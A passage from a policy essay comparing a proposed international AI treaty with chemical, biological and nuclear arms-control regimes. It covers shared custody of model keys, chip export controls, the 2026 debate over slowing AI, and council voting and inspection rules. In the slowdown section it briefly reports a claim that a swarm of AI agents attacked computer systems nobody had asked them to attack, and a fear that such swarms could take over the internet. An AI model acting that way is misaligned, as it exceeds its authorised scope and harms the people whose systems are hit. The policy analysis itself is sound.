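Joint custody would let the leaders in AI keep their models and chips but not use them alone. Finke describes proposals in which treaty parties collectively hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so any party could halt AI development by withholding its key.

The same idea could apply to a model. Its owner encrypts the weights with a key, which is a very large number K. One government receives a random number R, and the other receives K − R. With suitable arithmetic, neither government can learn anything about K from its own number, but the two can add their numbers to recover it. Similar methods can divide a key among many holders and set how many of them must agree to recover it.

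The encryption would be secure, but the owner had the weights before encrypting them and may have kept another copy. Joint custody of a model therefore has the same weakness as deletion. Joint custody of chips is more promising because an owner cannot duplicate a chip. Baker and colleagues discuss tamper-proof chips that would block prohibited work even in a data centre that inspectors had not found. Existing chips are not secure enough. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop controls that could withstand tampering by a capable state, and existing chips would then need replacing or refitting. Finke cautiously assumes that a treaty would have to do without shared keys, in which case the main reason to comply would be the damage to a violator's reputation.

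Whether joint custody would be fair depends on who held the keys. If every party held one and all had to agree, any small country could shut down the world's AI, but if only the largest possessors held them, everyone else would need their permission. The MIRI agreement is closer to the second arrangement. One of its possible methods of control is a remote switch that would let the Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, disable chips if it could not verify compliance.

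### Giving every country the same models

Leaders could also let late developers catch up by giving them the best models. This would spare newcomers the wait of several years that they face under a cap. Inspectors would not have to confirm that models had been deleted, but recipients could not be sure that a leader had given them its best model.

It would do little to narrow the gap in chips between countries. The United States would still have several times as much computing capacity as China, and a country with few chips could run only a few copies of its new model.

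Releasing a model's weights is also the most dangerous way to make countries equal. Scher and colleagues fear that malicious actors will use AI for large cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. A company that runs its own model can refuse requests for help with either, watch for suspicious customers and close their accounts. Once it has published the weights, it can do none of this, and other people can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The CWC forbids its parties to transfer chemical weapons to anyone, even to make countries equal.

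Giving the weights only to governments would be safer, but the risk of a leak grows with the number of holders. If each government independently had a 1% chance of leaking its copy in any year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 2% with two holders and 85% (1 − 0.99¹⁹⁰) with 190. The 1% is illustrative, and some governments would do better, but one leak would be enough to make the model public.

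Publishing a leading model would add little danger if people can already download one nearly as good, but it would also do little to equalise countries' capabilities. If the leading model is far better than the best open one, publishing it would be both fairer and more dangerous. Leaders could avoid leaks by hosting the models themselves and giving every country an account, but they could then close the accounts.

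### What a rollback would cost

Nobody was earning a living from the chemical weapons that the CWC abolished. More than a billion people use AI, and Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of $100 billion by July 2026. At that rate, a ban on running AI models would cost the two companies more in five months of lost sales than the roughly $40 billion the United States spent over several decades on its entire chemical weapons destruction programme.

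Deleting only the models above the cap would cost less than this, because customers could switch to smaller ones. Lost revenue is also a poor measure of what users would lose, since many pay nothing or would pay more if they had to. Governments would give up future gains as well as present ones. Finke assumes that the parties to an AI treaty would expect unrestricted development to bring a substantial and lasting increase in economic growth.

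A company with 100,000 H100s would also lose about $3.1 billion in chips alone if it had to give them up, at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each. Unlike the chemical stockpiles, which belonged to governments, most AI chips belong to companies and their investors. Scher and colleagues suggest that the American government could compulsorily acquire chips to centralise them. The Constitution requires compensation for this, and presumably would for destroying the chips as well. Scher and colleagues expect even their milder plan to impose costs on industry and financial markets.

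### Whether the possessors' reasons carry over to AI

The main states with chemical weapons considered them obsolete when they gave them up, and most had nuclear weapons or a strong ally to fall back on. AI is neither obsolete nor easy to replace. Scharre and Lamberth cite Sean Watts's finding that weapons already integrated into military operations tend to be hard to regulate, and Rebecca Crootof's finding that the same is true of weapons that are the only means of achieving some goal. AI is spreading through civilian life as well as armed forces, and Scharre and Lamberth think its many uses make a ban on all military AI infeasible.

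Some conditions are more favourable to giving up existing models and chips. Arms control is easier when only a few countries have to agree, and almost all frontier training takes place in two. States accept limits more readily when their rivals do the same. Governments also fear what weaker states and terrorists might do with AI, as they did with poison gas.

Nerve gas was dangerous in storage, so destroying it removed the danger, but the fear of superintelligence is mostly about models that have not been built yet. A government that agrees with Scher and colleagues has a strong reason to stop new training, and much less reason to delete a model that has been answering customers' questions for a year without disaster. This will change if companies build models that are dangerous simply to run. A rollback would therefore become more necessary the longer governments waited, but the models would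 also become more valuable and their owners more reluctant to give them up.

States have sometimes scrapped weapons they still valued. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed by name the ships its parties had to scrap, and the naval powers gave up dozens, largely to avoid an expensive arms race. Under the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to phase out more than 4,000 nuclear warheads, though neither treaty required complete disarmament.

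A similar AI treaty might set a common ceiling on each country's chips. If the ceiling were China's present capacity, the United States would have to scrap about 84% of its own, by RAND's figures. The two leaders would then be equal, and every other country would have less but could build up to the ceiling. China would not have to scrap any chips, so the United States would want something in return.

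### The nuclear ban that every possessor refused

Most countries have tried to replace the NPT's two classes of states with one rule. In July 2017 a UN conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to one, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining, according to the American Society of International Law.

The United Nations' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017) forbids every party to develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It has no date that entitles anyone to keep them, and it offers possessors two ways to join:

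- A state can eliminate its weapons first and then join. An international authority designated by the parties verifies afterwards that the programme has gone for good.
- A state can join while it still has weapons. It must take them out of service at once and submit a plan for destroying them within 60 days. The other parties approve the plan and set the final deadline.

Under the treaty, the possessor is expected to pay either way. The treaty also reverses the NPT's approach, which requires inspections only of states without nuclear weapons, by placing stricter requirements on former possessors. A former possessor must accept safeguards that give credible assurance that it has no undeclared nuclear material. Other parties may keep their existing safeguards, provided these cover all their declared nuclear material.

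An AI treaty could offer the same two routes for chips, because inspectors could use certificates and serial numbers to check past destruction. Joining after disarming would not work for models, because a company that deleted its weights before inspectors arrived could never prove that it had kept no copy.

On paper, the nuclear ban treaty is what India asked for in the 1990s, a universal rule with a deadline for disarmament. Neither India nor any other nuclear-armed state has joined it. By the end of November 2026 it had 75 parties and 26 further signatories, according to a UN report carried by allAfrica as *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), while more than 12,000 warheads remained and their number was expected to rise. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) lists the nine nuclear powers, the NATO countries, Japan, South Korea and Australia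 among the absentees, so countries that rely on an ally's weapons have stayed out too.

When the UN adopted the nuclear ban treaty, the United States, Britain and France said in a joint statement that joining was "incompatible with the policy of nuclear deterrence", as JURIST's *UN adopts historic nuclear disarmament treaty* (2017) reported. The UK government added that it would not accept any argument that the treaty could come to bind non-parties through customary law. These states wanted to keep their weapons, and none of them objected that the ban treated them unfairly.

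Supporters of the treaty argue that it can make nuclear weapons less legitimate and strengthen the norm against using them, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance*. They never expected it to disarm anyone by itself. Its first review conference ended on 4 December 2026 with a declaration attacking "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). The parties also agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but postponed a trust fund to pay for it, Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports. The treaty has not yet removed any warheads, though five years is a short time in which to judge a norm. Governments banned the use of poison gas in war in 1925 and did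 not agree to destroy their stocks until 1993.

If countries behind in AI drafted a ban that required a full rollback of existing models and chips, the United States and China could ignore it, as the nuclear-armed states have ignored the nuclear ban. It might also attract fewer members than the nuclear ban. Most parties to that treaty gave up very little, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty already forbade them nuclear weapons. A country that joined an AI ban would give up something it could otherwise lawfully build, while the United States and China kept building it.

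However, late developers and their allies might have more influence over AI than over nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers need nothing from the nuclear ban's members to keep their warheads, but American companies cannot replace their most advanced chips without Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines. Taiwan and the Netherlands could make a universal AI ban very hard to ignore if they were willing to defy the United States, which they both depend on for defence.

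## Export controls and access to chips under a universal ban

The best AI chips come from a handful of factories, so a treaty could set the same training limit for everyone and still leave a few governments to decide who gets the chips. Members of the chemical and biological weapons conventions have argued for decades over a similar problem, in which some members control what others can buy even though all are under the same ban.

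### Promises of peaceful trade

Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to carry out the treaty in a way that "avoids hampering" one another's economic and technological development. Subject to the rest of the convention, members have the right to make, buy, sell and use chemicals, and they undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of chemicals, equipment and scientific information for peaceful purposes. They may not restrict peaceful trade among themselves in ways "incompatible with the obligations undertaken under this Convention", and they must review their trade rules with this in mind. Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention contains a similar commitment on biological materials and equipment.

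These articles matter most to countries that had no weapons to destroy. Under the CWC such a country opened its civilian chemical industry to inspectors and expected to be able to buy what that industry needed. But the phrase "fullest possible" sets no minimum, and governments disagree about which restrictions are incompatible with the convention. Some think members may not restrict trade with each other beyond what the convention itself requires, while others think they may maintain any restriction that helps keep chemicals out of weapons.

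### The Australia Group

The dispute is mostly about the Australia Group, an informal association of exporting countries. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) traces it to the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s. A UN investigation into the use of chemical weapons found that ingredients and equipment had come from several Western countries, and in 1985 fifteen governments formed the group to coordinate their export controls. It has covered biological weapons since 1991 and now has 42 member countries plus the European Union.

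The Australia Group agrees on five lists of goods: ingredients of chemical weapons, equipment for chemical plants, equipment for biological work, human and animal germs and toxins, and plant diseases. A company that wants to export a listed item needs a licence from its own government. The government decides alone, but it tells the other members when it refuses a licence, and they agree not to approve the same sale without consulting it. Governments can also block exports of unlisted items if they suspect that the buyer wants them for weapons.

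Many of these goods have civilian uses. A fermenter can grow vaccines as well as anthrax. A country can therefore join the CWC, declare its chemical plants, pass every inspection and still be refused equipment by a German or American official. During the CWC negotiations, the non-aligned states, a bloc that includes Iran, India and Pakistan, argued that Article XI would prohibit such barriers.

The group's admission rules add to the grievance. A new member must make, export or tranship controlled goods, and every existing member must agree to let it in. A country that only buys such goods cannot qualify, and no African country belongs. Since 2014 outsiders have been able to declare that they follow the group's rules without joining, but by mid-2025 only Kazakhstan had done so. Brockmann suggests that other governments may see this status as second-class membership. The Australia Group (2026)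 reported that Albania and Montenegro had since made the same declaration.

The dispute continues under the BWC too. Sharma (2025) analysed statements by governments from the global South to a working group on strengthening the convention, and found that Article X was one of their two main points of contention. China has taken the complaint to the UN General Assembly, which passed Chinese resolutions on "peaceful uses" of technology in 2021, 2022 and 2024. None of the Australia Group's 42 countries voted for any of them. Brockmann believes the resolutions attracted support by combining many old grievances about sanctions and licences, and that they also reflect China's rivalry with the United States.

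### What the exporters say

The exporters reply that the conventions oblige them to control trade. As the Australia Group points out, Article I of the CWC forbids members to help anyone make chemical weapons, and Article VI requires them to ensure that people do not misuse toxic chemicals and their ingredients. A government that let its companies sell to any member without checking the sales could break both articles.

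History supports keeping export controls on treaty members. Syria was a member of the CWC when it used sarin in 2017, and the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme for years after joining the BWC. A state can be in good standing simply because nobody has proved a violation. Iran's complaint about the Australia Group is also awkward, since the group was formed because Western companies had helped Iraq gas Iranian soldiers.

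Exporters also argue that controls make trade easier. The Australia Group argues in its 2026 statement that companies can sell sensitive goods only because licensing provides "confidence, trust and assurance", and it promises in its guidelines not to impede trade that could not contribute to weapons. In *Statement by H.E. Dr Gregory French*, Australia's ambassador to the OPCW presented the controls as compatible with Article XI. In 2004 the UN Security Council required every state to have such export controls. Many countries have introduced them since, most using some version of the Australia Group's lists.

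This is a good case for having controls, but a weaker one for letting each exporter judge its own customers. A government can refuse a licence for commercial or political reasons and call it caution, and outsiders rarely see the evidence. India's record suggests that some objectors minded being excluded more than they minded the controls. It joined the group in 2018, although it still abstained on all three of China's resolutions rather than voting against them.

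### Trade with states outside the convention

The CWC restricts trade with states that have not joined. Its Verification Annex forbids members to supply these states with Schedule 1 chemicals such as sarin. Since 2000 it has also forbidden trade with them, in either direction, in Schedule 2 chemicals such as thiodiglycol, which is used in inks and can be turned into mustard gas. Members may sell them Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, which industry uses in bulk. But the buyer's government must first provide a certificate in which it names the end user and the purpose and promises not to pass the chemicals on.

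These limits depend on whether a state has joined the convention, not on its wealth. Israel, a rich country with an advanced chemical industry, has not ratified the convention, so members may not sell it thiodiglycol. They may sell it to Niger, one of the poorest countries in the world, because Niger has joined. A state can escape the limits by joining, but it can do nothing that guarantees it a licence from a member of the Australia Group.

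### Chips inside and outside the MIRI agreement

The MIRI agreement would restrict countries outside it, as the CWC does, but far more severely. Article I would deny them any AI chips, and any factories for making them, that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. Members would need permission from the agreement's technical body to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to a non-member, and it would normally refuse. Sales of other advanced chips would also need its authorisation. The draft classes any chip made with a 28-nanometre process or better as advanced, a level manufacturers reached around 2011, so the rule would cover the processors in ordinary phones and laptops.

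Non-members could still rent AI chips in member countries over the internet, and inspectors would monitor their use. Scher and colleagues add that members could later cut off access to these chips, and to AI models, if necessary. Members could make and own chips without other countries acting to stop them, which the paper intends as a reason to join. The restrictions depend on membership, as they do in the CWC. But Israel can do without thiodiglycol much more easily than a modern economy could do without chips, so most countries would have little choice but to join.

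Members could keep using their chips under supervision, for non-AI work and for permitted training and running of models. Scher and colleagues compare this to nuclear safeguards, which let a country have nuclear material as long as inspectors can confirm that its use is peaceful. Members could normally sell AI chips to each other.

Every sale of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, which at first would include only the United States and China. The Council would consider whether the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues propose stricter rules for this equipment than for chips because chips last only a few years, while a factory can produce them for much longer. They worry about a country that joins, builds up a chip industry and then withdraws.

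This rule would put members in much the same position as the CWC members that complain about the Australia Group. India could comply with every article of the treaty and still need American and Chinese permission to equip a chip factory. The rule would also apply to sales within a country, so China could block new machines for a plant in Arizona. The United States and China would have equal vetoes, even though the United States and its allies are far ahead in the industry.

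Taiwan would be a special case because it makes most of the world's advanced chips and many governments, including China's, do not recognise it as a state. If it counted as a non-member, the technical body would normally refuse it the chipmaking machines that everyone else's supply depends on. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could promise to follow the agreement without signing it, as it already does with the NPT, and admit inspectors.

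Even for finished chips, a member's access would not be guaranteed. The presumption of approval would guide the technical body, but the article on chip sales does not oblige anyone to sell. The United States could comply fully with the agreement and still forbid Nvidia to supply China. Article XI of the CWC is vague, but it at least bars members from maintaining restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with the convention. The Executive Council could also limit the number of AI chips made worldwide each year, allowing for replacements and modest growth but preventing stockpiling. The article has no rule for dividing a limited supply, so the richest buyers could take most of it.

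### American chip controls

The United States already restricts chip exports without a treaty. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), it began controlling exports of chipmaking equipment to China as early as 2019. It began restricting AI chip exports to adversaries in 2022 and tightened those controls in each of the next three years. In January 2025, the Biden administration also capped exports of computing power to most countries. The government has since withdrawn those caps and allowed exports of some advanced chips to China. Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared allowing those exports to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Digital Watch's *Amodei warns US AI chip exports to China risk national security*.

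These controls seem to be slowing China down. Feith (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as the best from China's Huawei, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Feith, who supports the controls, credited them with much of the gap. Chinese executives have complained of the same effect. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, who said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

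| Control | Who faces it | Who decides | How a country can escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWC trade limits | States outside the convention | The members, in the treaty | Join |
| Australia Group lists | Potentially any buyer | Each exporting government | No certain way |
| MIRI rule on AI chips | States outside the agreement | The technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | Join, then find a willing seller |
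| MIRI rule on chipmaking equipment | Everyone | The United States and China together | Persuade both |
| American chip controls | Mainly China and other adversaries | The American government | Persuade Washington |

### The slowdown debate of autumn 2026

In September 2026, chip controls became part of the argument about slowing AI down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

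The plan had three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic promised to do this immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where competition law or other rules hindered them. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

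This proposal was much weaker than a universal pause. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and promised that it would not sacrifice America's lead. According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story, he warned in the essay that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger" to the world. He called for continued restrictions on sales of the best chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but acknowledged that slowing AI globally would require China's cooperation.

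Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for a slowdown the same weekend. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, responded on Monday 14 September. He said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance, and called for open and inclusive development. He neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown in the reported remarks.

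An editorial in China's state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), Xin Qiang of Fudan University argued that AI governance should not become a tool to lock in existing technological advantages or constrain other countries. Two days later, Qi quoted telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who predicted that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the talk of slowing down a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming edge.

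The experts a state newspaper quotes are a better guide to the official line than to Chinese opinion. But the official line does not deny the danger, and the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks. The official complaint is that the United States wants help from a country it is trying to hold back. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States was also restricting China's access to computing power. Relations were already poor. The previous week, American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy American models through distillation. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

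The American government did not want a slowdown either. On 13 September President Trump said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted the need for "guardrails" but said that Congress would not lead on regulating AI safety. Trump also rejected international AI governance at the UN. But during Xi's state visit in September, the United States and China agreed to a narrower step, setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline may help in an emergency, but it doesn't restrict AI development.

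In November, Amodei (2026) welcomed the hotline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and repeated that the United States should seek China's cooperation on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He outlined American legislation that would include speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. By early December he sounded slightly more open. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that he said a temporary halt might be worth considering if other major countries joined, but doubted that it would last. The alternatives he listed again included controls on chip exports.

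### Which objections a universal cap would meet

A universal cap would address Ma's suspicion that American companies would keep advancing while others slowed down, provided that inspectors could enter American data centres as well as Chinese ones. Because it would bind both countries, it would also address Johnson's worry that China would overtake the United States if the United States stopped alone. It would partly answer Amodei's objection to a pause by forbidding authoritarian states from building more powerful AI first, although his doubt that such a deal would hold remains serious.

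A universal ban would not satisfy Trump. He thinks that whoever wins AI wins everything and that the United States is winning, so he has no reason to accept a treaty that leaves no country ahead. Making the treaty fairer would only strengthen his objection, because the United States is the country that would give up a lead.

The charge that chip controls are meant to contain China would partly survive, because a cap on training does not by itself require anyone to sell chips. A cap would make the controls matter less for training. A country with 1,000 chips an eighth as fast as H100s would reach the training limit in about three months instead of 12 days, which is inconvenient but hardly decisive. But slower chips would still limit how many copies of a model the country could run. With everyone training under the same limit, chips would account for more of the remaining gap between countries,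 and China would have even more reason to resent the controls.

The United States would have a reason to keep export controls under a universal ban, much like the Australia Group's reason for keeping its own. A member that had lawfully bought 100,000 H100s could expel the inspectors and finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 12 days, and no promise made on joining the treaty could rule that out. But the United States could do the same with the far larger number of chips it already has, so a treaty that treated only the buyers as a risk would not treat its members equally.

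An obvious bargain would be for China to open its data centres to inspection and for the United States to let it buy chips to put in them. This would answer Lee's question concretely, and the MIRI rule on chip sales comes close to such a bargain. To make it reliable, the treaty would have to let exporters refuse a member only on stated grounds, such as evidence of cheating, and let someone other than the exporter review the refusal. Otherwise the members would probably repeat the argument over Article XI. Amodei offers China no such trade, since he asks for cooperation but would keep the controls.

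Poorer countries have their own interest in a right to buy chips. The American caps of January 2025 showed that restrictions aimed at a rival can spread to countries outside the rivalry. A right to buy would protect poorer countries from this, but it would not help governments that could not afford the chips. Those governments would need a quota or a fund.

The objection about chipmaking would be the hardest to answer. A treaty that restricted both new equipment and research into better chips would keep Huawei behind Nvidia for as long as it lasted, whatever it said about sales of finished chips. One safety reason for these restrictions is that a country with its own advanced factories could rearm quickly after leaving the treaty. But China would give up its main way of becoming independent of American technology. It could use its veto on the Executive Council to keep new machines out of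 American factories, but not to get any delivered to China.

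## Inspection, voting and enforcement among unequal states

The MIRI agreement would give China one of only two seats on the council that runs the treaty, so China could keep new machines out of American factories. Countries without a seat would have to obey the same training limits without a vote on them. The Chemical Weapons Convention also holds all its members to one rule, but many more of them share the power to apply it.

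### How the CWC divides power

All 193 members of the CWC sit in the Conference of the States Parties, which meets in The Hague every year, sets policy and approves the budget. Each member has one vote, so Tuvalu's vote counts as much as China's. Members try to reach consensus. If they fail, a decision on a matter of substance needs two-thirds of those voting.

An Executive Council of 41 members runs the organisation between conferences. The conference elects its members from regional groups for two-year terms, and most groups reserve several seats for the countries with the most significant chemical industries.

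| Region | Seats | Seats that normally go to the largest chemical industries |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 9 | 3 |
| Asia | 9 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 3 |
| Western Europe and others, including the United States | 10 | 5 |
| Asia and Latin America in turn | 1 | 0 |

These arrangements give industrial countries extra influence, but no member has a veto. Decisions of substance need two-thirds of the whole council, or 28 votes. The IAEA, which served as the model for the OPCW, gives about the same weight to technical ability. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), 13 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's members elect the other 22.

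CWC members pay dues on the UN's scale, which depends mainly on national income. The United States and China each pay roughly a fifth of the budget, and the poorest members pay almost nothing. A member that falls two years behind can lose its vote.

### Routine and challenge inspections

The OPCW inspects ordinary chemical companies as well as former weapons sites. Members declare plants that handle listed chemicals above set quantities, and inspectors visit some of these plants to check the declarations. The quantities depend on the chemical and are the same in every country.

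The yearly limit on inspections also follows the same formula for every country, but it can leave factories in small chemical industries more likely to be inspected than those in large ones. For the lower-risk types of plant, the limit is three inspections plus 5% of the number of sites a country has declared, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 20 sites could receive four inspections, or one for every five sites, while a country with 1,000 sites could receive 20, or one for every 50. A factory in the first country could therefore be ten times as likely to be inspected as one in the second.

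A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection of any site in that country, declared or not. The inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop it, which it may do only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it takes three-quarters of the council, or 31 votes, so no great power can block an inspection alone. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. The accused country must give inspectors access within 108 hours of their arrival, though it may first cover equipment and log off computers to protect its secrets.

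No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows whether a powerful member would let the inspectors in. A request is an open accusation, and an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and might provoke the accused state to demand an inspection in return. After the Novichok attack on Sergei Skripal in 2018, Britain asked the OPCW to confirm which poison the attackers had used, but did not ask it to inspect any Russian laboratory.

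### The American exceptions

The United States took precautions in case another state requested an inspection. When the Senate approved the CWC in 1997, it required that no sample collected in the United States leave the country for analysis. Congress put the same rule into the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

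Neither provision fits the convention well. The CWC forbids reservations to its articles, and it lets the OPCW send samples to approved laboratories abroad so that nobody has to rely on the inspected country's laboratories. Congress adopted the provisions because the Constitution limits searches of private property and chemical companies feared for their trade secrets. But most governments could find similar reasons, and a small country that passed such a law would probably face more pressure to repeal it.

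The 1998 act made private companies obey an arms control treaty, and Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for doing so. The act is also a precedent for a powerful country deciding in advance which parts of a treaty it might ignore. An American law on AI inspections could let the president keep foreign inspectors out of any data centre that does military work. The MIRI agreement would bar inspectors from taking data or storage devices away from a training site, a restriction similar to the rule on samples, but it would apply in every country.

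### The biological convention's missing inspectors

The BWC has no inspections. A member that suspects a violation can call for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto an investigation. Russia complained to the Council in 2022 with allegations about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

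Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have added inspectors. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a draft of about 200 pages that provided for declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected violations. That July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it. He argued that it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and commercial secrets at risk. Wasil and colleagues also attribute the American objection to concern about proprietary information.

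The first part of Mahley's argument was reasonable. A laboratory needs only a small culture to start making a biological weapon and can clean its equipment quickly, so inspectors might find nothing at a guilty site. But many American allies thought imperfect inspections would be better than none. The negotiators worked by consensus, which in theory gave every country the same power to stop them. But the other countries did not go on without the United States, because the protocol would then have left out the world's largest biotechnology industry.

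Members set up a new working group in 2022 to look at compliance and verification, among other things, and its talks continue. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with an AI verification system. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the working group in Geneva on 7 December 2026 that AI could greatly increase the danger of biological weapons, which "could unleash a catastrophe from which the world never recovers".

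### Syria loses its vote

The CWC's members can suspend a violator's rights, recommend joint measures against it and refer grave cases to the Security Council, which alone can order sanctions that bind every country. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over Syria's chemical attacks. That autumn Russia vetoed an extension for the joint UN and OPCW team that had been identifying the attackers, and the team had to disband.

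The CWC's members then used their own votes to bypass the veto. In June 2018 a special session of the conference voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW itself identify those responsible. Its new investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in 2017. In July 2020 the Executive Council voted 29 to three, one vote more than the two-thirds needed, to give Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the conference voted 87 to 15 to suspend its voting rights and its right to stand for the council.

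Syria was the first OPCW member to have its voting rights suspended, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). The punishment was mild, and Bashar al-Assad's government gave up nothing in response. In May 2026, well after rebels had overthrown Assad, the OPCW announced that dozens of chemical bombs and rockets left over from his rule had been found. On 9 July the Executive Council restored Syria's rights and approved plans to destroy some of the newly declared stock. *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026), an article from the Syrian state news agency, reports that the decision was by consensus.

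### Russia loses its seat

OPCW members have never suspended Russia's rights, despite the two Novichok attacks and American accusations that Russian troops used a choking agent in Ukraine, all of which Russia denies. But in November 2023 they did not re-elect Russia to the Executive Council, where it had sat since the OPCW began, and it has lost every election since. *Россия в четвёртый раз подряд не вошла в Исполнительный совет ОЗХО* (2026), by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, reports that Russia received 46 votes on 24 November 2026 and finished behind Poland and Estonia.

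Russia objects that these results are political. Герцен (2025), in *Россия не вошла в исполнительный совет ОЗХО на 2026 год*, reported that after the 2025 vote Russia's foreign ministry insisted the country met every criterion for membership. The complaint has some basis, since the treaty reserves one Eastern European seat for the region's leading chemical industry and Russia has a strong claim to it. However, the treaty reserves the seat this way only "as a rule".

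Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained this November that a bloc with common military and political interests now held more than a third of the council. Теляшев (2026), in *Более трети мест в совете ОЗХО заняли страны с единым политическим интересом*, reports that he also thought this altered the principles of the convention. With just over a third of the council's 41 votes, 14 members can block any decision of substance, because it needs 28. They can also guarantee that a challenge inspection goes ahead, because stopping one takes 31. But they cannot pass anything alone, and any CWC member can defeat an amendment by voting against it.

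Giving each state one vote gives weak states some influence over strong ones, but no way to force them to comply. Russia's election defeats show that a great power without a veto can suffer politically for its conduct. But Russia keeps its vote in the conference, and the defeats do not give inspectors access to Russian laboratories. If members referred Russia to the Security Council, it could veto the resolution.

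### A council of two

The MIRI agreement would strengthen enforcement and put far fewer countries in charge of it. Its Executive Council would set policy and the budget, approve challenge inspections, judge violations and appoint the head of the technical body. The council could act only by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. If delay would be dangerous, the head of the technical body could change the training limits without waiting for the council, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

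The council could choose other parties to join some of its discussions. Other parties could also suggest amendments, but the council could ignore them. Amendments that the council itself proposed would take effect as soon as all its members agreed, so the United States and China could rewrite the treaty for everyone. Even the NPT gives its five nuclear-weapon states less power, since they can block an amendment but cannot impose one on the other parties.

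Scher and colleagues write that their council emulates the IAEA's board, but the resemblance is slight, since the board has 35 members and no vetoes. They also want the council's members to pay the whole regular budget. Poorer countries would then owe no dues, but the technical body would depend on two governments for its money.

Scher and colleagues start the council with two members mainly because no AI agreement could work without the consent of the United States and China. Most frontier development takes place in these two countries, and Scher and colleagues expect them to have an outsized say whatever the text provides. The agreement can also be changed more quickly when fewer countries have to approve. They see consensus as a protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits. They leave the council's eventual membership to negotiation and expect it to grow to include other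 powerful countries, or countries with particular leverage over AI.

The obvious objection is that a two-member council would bring back two classes of state. The MIRI agreement gives no country a right to train above the cap, so it avoids the NPT's division between states that may have the technology and states that may not. But the other parties would have to obey the council's decisions. The council can grant exceptions to the cap through a technical body whose head it appoints and can dismiss. If Washington and Beijing agreed to exempt their own projects, no other party could stop them.

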